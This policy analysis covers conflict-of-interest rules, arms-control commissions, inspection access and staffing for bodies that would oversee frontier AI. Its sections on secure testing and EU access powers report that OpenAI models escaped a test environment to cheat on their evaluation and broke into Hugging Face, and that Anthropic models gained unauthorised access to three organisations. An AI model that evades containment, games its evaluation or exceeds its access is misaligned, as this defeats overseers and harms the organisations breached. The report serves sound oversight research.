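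A dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how an indirect tie can damage trust in a panel. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 a joint meeting of experts convened by the UN's food and health agencies concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. EU governments were due to vote that week on renewing its licence.

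The next day the Guardian reported that the meeting's chair, Alan Boobis, also held a senior post at the International Life Sciences Institute, a research group funded largely by industry. In 2012 the institute received $500,000 from Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, and a slightly larger sum from a pesticide trade association. Boobis replied that the post was unpaid.

This was good evidence of an apparent conflict, but only weakly suggested that the result was biased. IARC had asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all, while the joint meeting asked whether people were likely to get cancer from the amounts in food. IARC relied on published research, while the joint meeting also considered companies' unpublished studies, so the two groups could have disagreed even if no member had any ties. Six months before the joint meeting, the EU's food safety authority had also found a cancer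 hazard unlikely.

IARC also faced a dispute over Christopher Portier, an American scientist who advised its glyphosate group as an "invited specialist". IARC gives this role to people who have useful knowledge but may have a conflict of interest. They join the discussion but not the final classification, so Portier had no part in that decision. Soon after the meeting, he began paid work for lawyers who went on to sue Monsanto over glyphosate. He denies that the work affected his views.

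### Independence rules for the EU and UN panels

The EU's Scientific Panel has stricter entry rules than the UN's panel on AI, as its closer role in enforcement would suggest.

| Question | EU Scientific Panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do the rules exclude? | Employees and contractors of AI providers, if the tie could affect their independence | UN employees |
| When must members disclose interests? | Before appointment and whenever circumstances change | At nomination and on an ongoing basis |
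| Must the public see the declarations? | Yes | The founding resolution does not require it |
| Who deals with a conflict? | The secretariat; the AI Office can dismiss a member | The founding resolution does not specify |
| Is there a national limit? | Normally three per European country | Two per nationality |

Under the European Commission's 2025 regulation, members' declarations of interest must cover close relatives and any interest that people might reasonably think compromises a member's independence. The European Commission (2025) promised in its call for applicants to publish the declarations on a dedicated website. The list of banned ties doesn't include shares in a developer, so members must declare such shares but aren't automatically excluded for holding them. The article on independence also sets no waiting period before a member can take a job with a developer.

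The panel's rules do not apply to the Commission's other advisers. Four days after the Commission appointed the panel, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported objections to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise on industrial uses of AI.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose their interests. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it explicitly included "potential and perceived" conflicts, words the final text drops. The final text also allows no more than two members with the same affiliation, such as the same company.

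The resolution has no recusal procedure. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed rules and left the panel to write its own. By contrast, the governments that belong to the UN's climate panel set its conflict rules themselves.

Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The EU rules would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI models. Such ties are probably less risky on a panel that only synthesises research than on one that helps a regulator decide whom to investigate, but the public still needs to know which members drafted which findings.

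### The dispute over the UN panel's funders

The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report listed the panel's donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on technology wealth. The report also contained no declarations of interest from individual members.

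Tucker and colleagues contrasted this with practice elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up its own committee with rules on recusal. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link a government's money to a particular report.

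They stressed that missing declarations were "not evidence of capture". Their article also followed its own advice. One writer disclosed having served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the article disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network.

A more serious accusation followed on 25 September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported for the British news outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to people who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the outlet's investigation. It had presented disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the panel's safeguards, but neither determines what a member must do once a conflict is known.

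Four days before Ahmed's article, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published its brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. In its press release, the panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Such a harsh finding makes it harder to believe that the donors had bought a favourable verdict. It doesn't prove independence, because criticism of OpenAI could help its rivals, and some donors to AI research want stricter rules for every developer.

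### Ties that an AI panel would have to manage

Equity is the easiest tie to measure but can be hard to remove, because people who leave a privately owned developer often keep shares they cannot readily sell. Under the ozone rules, their old job would no longer count as a conflict, but the shares would. A general threshold affects the developer and all its rivals, so a member with a large holding should stay out of decisions on thresholds as well as cases about that developer.

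The exemption for mutual funds in the ozone rules is also less convincing for AI, because a few technology companies make up much of the value of many ordinary stock funds. But banning members from owning such funds would exclude almost anyone with a pension, so a panel would probably have to accept this small financial interest.

University AI departments commonly receive research grants from developers. Computing credits, which let researchers use a company's chips or models for free, can matter just as much. A laboratory that gets $300,000 of free computing a year may have to end its experiments if the company withdraws the credits. The ozone panel's list includes grants but not free services of this kind. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access and credits. An AI panel could ask members to declare such help at its market value. Any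 outside testers the panel relied on would need similar rules. The AI Office has discussed this problem at a workshop, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

Philanthropic funding is harder to judge because the money reaches researchers indirectly. Much AI safety research depends on a few foundations, including Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes it as having ties to Anthropic. A researcher it supports might hesitate to criticise Anthropic, or might favour stricter limits on every developer because the foundation does. The EU's ban on contracts with AI providers would not cover such a grant, although a member might still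 have to declare it. Excluding everyone with such funding would remove many of the people who study catastrophic risks full time, so requiring disclosure and limiting how many members share a funder seem more practical.

The prospect of future jobs is a bigger problem in AI than the ozone rules were designed to handle. A chemist on the ozone panel might never think of joining a refrigerator company, but leading AI developers pay researchers far more than universities do. A member of an AI panel could go easy on a possible employer without having applied for a job there. Banning members from working for a regulated developer for one year after they leave the panel would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter younger experts from joining, and they often have the most recent practical experience.

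National loyalty affects members even if they have no financial interests. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States voted against the appointments. The Inquirer quoted an American official who objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and warned of influence from authoritarian governments.

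A limit on nationality only partly addresses these worries. The United States has two seats on the UN panel by nationality, but nine members are based there, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Researchers' employers, visas and funding can tie them to a country as strongly as their nationality does. A fairer limit would count where members work as well as their nationality.

### Measuring bias

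The appearance of bias can discredit a correct finding, and real bias can go unnoticed in a panel whose members all look independent. Detecting real bias requires comparing the panel's decisions with its members' interests or with what later proved true.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied how nearly 1,400 members of US drug advisory committees voted over 15 years. On average, a member had about a 52% chance of voting in favour of the company whose drug was under review. The chance was about 63% for members with financial ties only to that company, and about 84% for those who sat on its advisory board but no competitor's. Members who also had ties to competing companies showed no clear bias.

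These figures don't prove that the money changed anyone's vote, since companies may choose advisers who already like their products. Ties to several developers wouldn't necessarily offset each other on an AI panel, because a looser threshold can benefit every developer, unlike a vote on one company's drug, which can help or hurt its competitors.

An AI panel could check whether industry ties bias its members' judgment by having all members privately record estimates before each major test. Suppose members with ties predict that a model will raise novices' success rate by 8 percentage points, the others predict 14, and the measured increase is 13. That one result could be luck, but if the members with ties guessed too low on most of 30 such questions, the parties would have good reason to limit their role. If their guesses were closer than the other members', excluding them would make the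 panel less accurate.

This method can't settle every suspicion of bias. Some thresholds concern disasters that nobody wants to observe, so the estimates can't be checked against outcomes. The method also can't detect bias in value judgements, such as how much risk the public should accept.

### Four ways to use industry experts

| Model | Existing example | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude people with industry ties | The EU's food safety authority | Current knowledge of how companies work |
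| Admit them and require disclosure | The ozone panel | Public trust, and protection against bias that members don't notice |
| Hear them only as witnesses | IARC's invited specialists | Help with questions that outsiders don't think to ask |
| Separate fact-finding from judgement | Oxford researchers' proposal for the UN panel, in part | Time, and a clear line between the two jobs |

Excluding people with industry ties is the simplest rule to explain and enforce. The European Food Safety Authority places unconditional restrictions on people who work for the food industry or hold investments in it, and its lawyers coordinate the screening of experts' declarations, according to EFSA's *Trusted science*. A food toxicologist can do good work at a university because the substances under review are available to study, but an academic usually cannot examine an unreleased AI model without its developer's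 permission. A panel that excluded industry completely might therefore set a minimum testing standard that the leading developers had already found inadequate.

Disclosure allows a panel to keep experts who have conflicts of interest and lets readers take those interests into account, but readers may do so poorly. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about their incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from a technical panel's work, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone. The ozone panel's rules are stronger because they combine disclosure with recusal.

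Witnesses can provide facts without gaining a vote. The EU panel can hold public hearings if at least three members ask, and the European Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. The EU has a separate Advisory Forum with 174 members from industry, academia and civil society, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). But a witness mostly answers the questions the panel asks. If panel members don't know that a new training method exists, they can't ask how to count its computation, and a company's witness has little reason to mention it.

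People from industry could help establish what a model can do, while people without industry ties decided whether it had crossed a threshold. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested something close to this in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, before the UN created its panel. They proposed a main committee of 15 to 20 experts that would exclude anyone who currently worked for industry or government or earned significant consulting fees from either, though former employees could join. Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists would supply the evidence, and each could include up to three people with industry ties. One passage applies the same limit to people with ties to civil society. An industry council would advise the main committee and could add footnotes to the committee's yearly report if all the council's members agreed.

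Three industry-linked members would make up 15% to 20% of a working group, too few to block a finding on their own under a two-thirds voting rule. But Morse and colleagues would have the groups decide by consensus, which could give each of the three an effective veto. The limit on industry-linked members would work better if the groups could vote when consensus failed, or had to publish minority views as the ozone committees do.

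The proposal would also let a council of 40 governments rewrite the yearly report by a two-thirds vote. This would protect the experts from companies but leave them exposed to political pressure. Governments should be able to reject a proposed threshold but not change the measurements behind it.

Fact and judgement are also hard to separate completely. The specialists who choose the tasks in a test influence its result, and a developer's employee could favour tasks that the company's model fails. The main committee could reduce this risk by approving the test plan before anyone runs the test. This would add perhaps a few weeks to each new test, but the committee could reuse an approved plan for later models.

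Published declarations of interest and recusal may be enough for a panel that only reviews research, because anyone can check its reasoning against the same studies. A body whose findings can stop a release needs stricter rules, particularly if it relies on evidence the public can't see. It would do best to separate advisers from voting members, so that developers' engineers could explain how their systems work without voting on a limit that would bind their employer.

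## Ruling on unclear cases and gaining access to secret information

Even a careful definition leaves some unforeseen cases unclear. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles and barred both sides from testing ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode". In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, apparently tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union might have been turning an air defence into a missile defence, or using a convenient radar to measure its own missile tests. The treaty did not define "in an ABM mode", so nobody could say whether using the radar this way broke the rule.

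Someone has to answer such questions early, before doubts lead to accusations, as they did in the long dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Sidney Graybeal, who handled the radar case for the United States, told senators that delay "adds suspicions and uncertainties" and could encourage the other side to test the limits further (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

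Graybeal did not think that a more exact treaty would have prevented the problem. If the negotiators had defined "tested in an ABM mode" with numerical limits, Soviet engineers could have designed a system that stayed just outside them. A general phrase makes it easier to challenge unexpected behaviour, but only if the parties have a forum for settling what the phrase covers.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

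The ABM Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to create the Standing Consultative Commission. They set it up in December 1972, and it met in Geneva at least twice a year from May 1973. The negotiators could not predict future inventions, so the two countries had to discuss limits in the commission if either developed missile defences based on new physical principles, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

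Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy, two secretaries and as many advisers as it wanted. Graybeal, the first American commissioner, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space activities, and his deputy was a brigadier general. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was a brigadier general and his deputy was a civilian. All of them were officials, and the Americans followed instructions that the president had approved. The commission had no neutral member, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed.

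The commission met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other commissioner's consent. This let officials speak frankly about secret weapons. They could also ask about something odd without newspapers concluding that the other side had cheated. The American government told several congressional committees about any understandings the commission reached.

By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet conduct, and the Soviet Union had raised five about American conduct. These are some of the main ones:

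| Raised by | Concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The SA-5 radar's tracking of ballistic missiles | The tracking stopped soon after the Americans asked about it |
| United States | Unfamiliar silos that might have held extra missiles | The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts, and American analysts later agreed |
| United States | The SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced | No violation, because the two sides had never agreed on how large a "light" missile could be |
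| Soviet Union | Shelters over American missile silos, which could block the view from satellites | The United States made the shelters about half as large |

In the SS-19 case, the United States announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile in 1972, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. Graybeal told the senators that such one-sided statements bind nobody else. The thresholds that AI developers set separately under the Seoul pledge have the same weakness.

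### How the commission clarified "tested in an ABM mode"

The Americans raised the radar question in early 1975. On 1 November 1978 the two commissioners, Ustinov and Robert Buchheim, who had succeeded Graybeal, initialled an agreed statement on the phrase. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) set out how the parties understood two paragraphs of the agreed statement. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* used matching words for the Soviet side.

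They agreed that the phrase did not apply to radars that a country built and used only to measure weapons tests. However, they restricted where the most powerful of these could stand. The restriction covered phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The treaty rates such a radar by its "potential":

potential = average power in watts × antenna area in square metres

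| Potential | Does it measure strategic missiles in flight? | Where it may stand |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 million | Yes or no | Only at the agreed ABM test ranges |
| Up to 3 million | Yes | At those ranges, or where test missiles land |
| Up to 3 million | No | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |

A measuring radar that emits 20,000 watts from an antenna of 100 square metres has a potential of 2 million watt-square metres. Doubling the antenna's area would raise the potential to 4 million and restrict the radar to the ABM test ranges.

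The commissioners also agreed that if a missile crossed a radar's field of view while the radar was doing its ordinary work, this would not count as tracking the missile, and neither side could cite it as evidence of a forbidden test. Any remaining doubts about a particular radar would come back to the commission.

The understanding took effect when the commissioners initialled it, without ratification. They wrote it after seeing a real case, and it combined an exact limit with a general phrase. But the suspicious tracking had stopped years earlier, so asking about it in private may have done more good than the later definition.

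### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The commission did much worse with a radar that American satellites found in 1983, which the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's border and face outwards (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia.

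Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, a purpose the treaty exempted from the rule. The treaty classified radars by purpose, but a large phased-array radar can both track satellites and warn of missiles. The Americans argued that the radar's position and direction made little sense for tracking satellites. The commission could not order an inspection or impose a penalty, so the Soviet side could repeat its explanation indefinitely.

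Politics made agreement harder. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the first Reagan administration played down the commission between 1981 and 1985, while accusations of Soviet cheating appeared in the press. The commission could still work when both sides wanted it to. In June 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union used it to sign two common understandings, one about the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

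The Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the Krasnoyarsk radar site in 1987 and soon halted construction. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that the radar violated the treaty. So this dispute, unlike the earlier one over the SA-5, was mainly about a false statement. A consultative body can clear up an honest misunderstanding through discussion, but it needs its own access to the facts when a party conceals the truth.

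### The line between missile defences

The ABM Treaty allowed defences against short-range missiles, and in the 1990s the United States wanted better ones. Russia feared that they could also stop its long-range missiles. Cerniello's *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* reports that negotiators in the commission took nearly four years to draw a line between the two kinds of defence. By then Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were also taking part.

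The negotiators finished in August 1997. Defences with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second were legal if their test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors had the same limits on test targets, and neither side could base them in space. But each country would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied with the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

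The negotiators had therefore settled the easier cases and left each country to judge the most contentious systems it built. Even this compromise never took effect, because President Clinton did not submit it to the Senate. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which ended the commission's work.

### New START's commission

New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, created a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. It also consisted of American and Russian officials who met in private, normally at least twice a year. But it had better evidence, because each country could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year and the two exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bombers. The commission could also change the treaty's technical protocol without ratification if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

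Better evidence did not settle every case. To meet the treaty's limits by 2018, the United States altered 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and stopped counting them toward those limits. Russia complained that it could not confirm the alterations had worked. The commission discussed the complaint for years without resolving it.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia called off a session planned for late 2022, then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its commission ended with it.

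Both commissions needed two governments to keep cooperating, and either government could stop the work by staying away. A technical body for AI could avoid this by ruling on whatever evidence it had, even if a party refused to take part. A party that disliked the likely answer would then gain little by refusing to attend, though it could still leave the agreement.

### The steps of a ruling

The record of these commissions suggests a five-step procedure.

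1. **Question.** A party, a developer or the body's own staff asks what a particular term means in a particular situation. A narrow question is easier to answer than a general accusation.
2. **Shared facts.** The body writes down what everyone accepts and marks what remains in dispute.
3. **Provisional reading.** The experts draft an interpretation and let the parties and affected developers comment before a deadline.
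4. **Answer.** The body publishes its interpretation and reasons, and puts any dangerous or commercially secret details in a confidential annex.
5. **Effect on later cases.** The interpretation applies to similar cases until the body or the parties change it.

Suppose an agreement covers every AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any other model of "equivalent capability". A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. By itself, the model completes 12 of 100 tests of breaking into computer networks. The developer then gives it a library of hacking programs, a place to keep notes and software that runs 50 copies of it at once. With these tools it completes 58 tests, more than most models above the threshold. The developer says the agreement doesn't cover the model, and one party to the agreement disagrees.

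The question is whether "capability" includes what a model can do with tools that the developer adds after training. The shared facts are the amount of training compute, a description of the tools and the two scores. If the scores were inconclusive, the body would first apply its rule for inconclusive results.

In their provisional reading, the experts say that the tools leave the training compute at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But they interpret "capability" to mean what a user can achieve, so the body should test the model with its tools. Another developer objects that almost any model could look dangerous if testers spent enough on tools. The experts accept this and narrow their reading to tools that the developer supplies or that a user could add for less than $10,000.

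The body's final ruling is that the agreement covers this model. The body publishes the rule about tools but keeps the hacking programs and test questions secret. The developer has 30 days to meet its new duties and is not penalized for relying on a reasonable reading of the old text. If another company later adds similar tools to a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the same rule applies unless the company can point to a relevant difference.

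The technical body must not use a ruling to change the agreement. It can decide what "equivalent capability" means, but if it thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too high, it has to propose a new one through the normal procedure. Otherwise experts could rewrite governments' obligations while claiming only to interpret them. The political body should also be able to overturn an interpretation by vote.

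### What a technical body needs to know

The body in this example could not rule without information that the developer would normally keep secret. Different cases call for different information:

| Information | What it can settle | Main harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Records of training runs and chip use | Whether a model crossed a compute threshold | Rivals learn the developer's methods |
| The model without its safeguards | What a skilled and malicious user could do | Criminals use the model |
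| The developer's internal test results | Whether the developer had evidence of danger | Readers learn how to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Records of incidents | Whether a model escaped control | Attackers learn of flaws that nobody has fixed |

Inspectors may need only the training records to settle a question about compute, so they would have no reason to copy the model. If they ask for the least sensitive evidence that can settle a case, there is less risk of a leak and the developer has fewer grounds for refusing.

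### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The OPCW, which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, where they may see production methods that competitors would like to copy. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A state normally gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to read confidential material about activities on its territory.

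The Director-General must investigate suspected leaks and can punish staff, and a special commission handles disputes between states over confidentiality. But under the convention, the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a chemical company that lost a secret would have little chance of compensation from it. AI developers would probably demand better terms, since a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars.

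For challenge inspections, the convention allows "managed access". The inspected state may limit what inspectors see in several ways:

- remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment
- log off computers
- restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all
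- in exceptional cases, allow only certain inspectors into a particular area

A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, if it won't let them into a company's laboratory, it might let them take a sample from the waste pipe. A restricted analysis could then show whether the sample contained a nerve agent without revealing what else the company makes.

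Managed access is well designed in principle but has hardly been tested in a real dispute, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. The rules on confidential data have been used much more, in thousands of routine inspections.

### Managed access to AI models

Supervised testing on the developer's premises is one of three main ways a technical body could adapt these rules for AI. Outside experts use the developer's computers while its staff watch. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, never leave the building. The drawback is that the developer sees the experts' secret questions.

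A secure test environment can protect both sides' secrets. The developer loads its model onto an isolated machine, the technical body loads its secret tests, and only the scores come out. Each side must first check that the machine does not let the other copy its material.

The machine must also keep the model from escaping. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a supposedly secure environment through an unknown flaw in third-party software. They did so to cheat on their own evaluation. A machine with no physical connection to a network would be much safer for such tests, but testers would have to build copies of the websites and services the model needs.

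Summary-only reporting limits the information disclosed from a test. As in a restricted chemical analysis, the report might give only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model passed the cut-off. This is the safest option for testing whether a model can design a pathogen, because the full transcript could contain instructions for making one. It also hides mistakes, so the body could have a second team with the same clearance check the summary against the full record.

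### The EU's access powers since August 2026

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, and can order a model off the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

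According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office's "first tool of choice" is a technical discussion with the developer. If that is not enough, the office may use its formal powers.

The European Commission has broad formal powers of access. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. Testers may ask to inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs, and their access can match that of the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep the tests secret.

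Outside experts who test models for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The Commission considers any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a public call.

The regulation also protects secrets when a developer defends itself. The developer sees the documents the Commission cites against it, with confidential passages blacked out. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file but may not show it to the developer. A technical body could use the same arrangement to let a developer challenge the facts of a case involving a competitor's secrets. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

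### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and a similar case in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a news report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext.

On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, mostly about safety and copyright, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents became public in October. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised Euronews reporting.

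In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers internal research, given its research exemption.

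More information about the incidents won't settle that legal question, and a final court judgment might take years. With a quick provisional ruling, developers would at least know how to treat their next test.

### Staff and budget

The EU has strong legal powers but few people to use them. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Other counts differ, perhaps because they cover different dates or groups of staff. The AI safety unit had more than 40 people and the whole AI Office more than 140, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety and compliance units together had 71 staff, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

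A unit of 36 people could do roughly ten thorough evaluations a year, a fraction of the number of models already above the EU's compute threshold. This estimate assumes that each evaluation takes eight people ten weeks, or 80 person-weeks, and that each person works 44 weeks a year, which gives the unit 1,584 person-weeks. It also assumes that half of that time goes to reading documents, questioning companies and answering their lawyers, which leaves 792 person-weeks for evaluations.

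Christoph cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. On the same assumptions, this many staff could do about 44 evaluations a year. At an assumed €150,000 per person, including offices and equipment, they would cost €24 million a year.

Computing could cost more than salaries. If the computing used to train a model cost €500 million and testers used 1% as much to bring out its abilities, one test would cost €5 million and ten would cost €50 million. A technical body could require the developer to supply the computing, but it would need enough money of its own to repeat a disputed test elsewhere.

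Money alone won't fill the posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had recruited some strong researchers for its safety unit but had not found a head for the unit or a lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as the adviser. It can also hire outside testers, though Christoph warns that few are qualified to assess frontier models.

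The alternative to a larger staff is to rely on what developers report. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, the signatories objected that the most demanding duties already depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Random checks would help, because a developer that expects one in five of its reports to be fully inspected has a reason to make all of them accurate.

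### Objections to secret rulings and wider access

A technical body that rules in secret could weaken a rule without the public noticing, and two governments could use it to agree to overlook each other's violations. Developers also could not follow rulings they never saw. Secrecy made the Standing Consultative Commission easier to dismiss, because the public saw few of its successes while accusations of cheating made headlines.

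The best reply is to keep the facts of a case secret where necessary but publish the rule. Even Graybeal, who wanted privacy while discussions were under way, thought officials should reconsider whether to publish the results. A technical body could also publish how many questions it received, how many it answered and how long it took. A few reviewers with access to the secret evidence could check that the published reasons were accurate. The public would still have to trust those reviewers, much as Americans had to trust the congressional committees that received reports on the commission.

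Access can also spread dangerous knowledge. Testers who learn how to get a weapon design out of a model could misuse that skill or teach it to others, and spies would have good reason to target the body's staff. States have also used inspections to spy. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. China and the United States could each reasonably fear the same from an inspector at one of their own AI companies.

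Hundreds of a developer's employees may already have the secret knowledge, so refusing all outside access would not keep it safe. Sharing it with a few more people adds some risk, but the body can keep that risk small by leaving the weights where they are and dividing a dangerous test among several testers so that none sees the whole answer. These precautions work less well against a government that wants to place a spy on the team. The inspected country could therefore be allowed to reject particular inspectors, as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not every qualified candidate.

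## Designing a technical body for a frontier AI agreement, with a worked case

Researchers have designed several technical bodies for AI. The designs differ most in how much experts may do before governments agree, and in what happens to a limit if governments never agree.

### The Coalition Technical Body

The most detailed design is in the draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, which has seven divisions:

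- chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards, to follow AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre
- chip use verification, to check that nobody uses those chips for forbidden training
- research controls, to decide which research needs monitoring and which is illegal
- information consolidation, to collect declarations, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports
- technical reviews, to test models and find out whether the thresholds need to change
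- administration and finance
- legal and compliance

The draft's ban on training runs starts at 10^24 FLOP because Scher and colleagues expected smaller models to be safe with 2025 methods, even if those methods improved somewhat. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, then a leading Chinese model, which took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. Hobbyists would not reach that level by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Both limits are best guesses. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the researchers would rather set the limits too low than too high.

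A sudden improvement in training methods would undermine both thresholds. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After a tenfold improvement, the limit on unmonitored groups of chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to one or two to keep training an equally capable model as slow as before. Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. This is one reason they would also restrict research into more efficient training.

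If such an improvement happened anyway and waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could lower a compute threshold immediately. The same power covers the size of unmonitored chip groups and the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each member has a veto, so with two members, either can let the change lapse by withholding consent.

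The emergency power may be weaker than it looks. Council members can veto any decision of the technical body, and the draft does not specify whether they can do so during the thirty days. If they can, they might end an emergency change within hours. The draft also has no explicit rule on whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on day 31. It has no rules on staff conflicts of interest.

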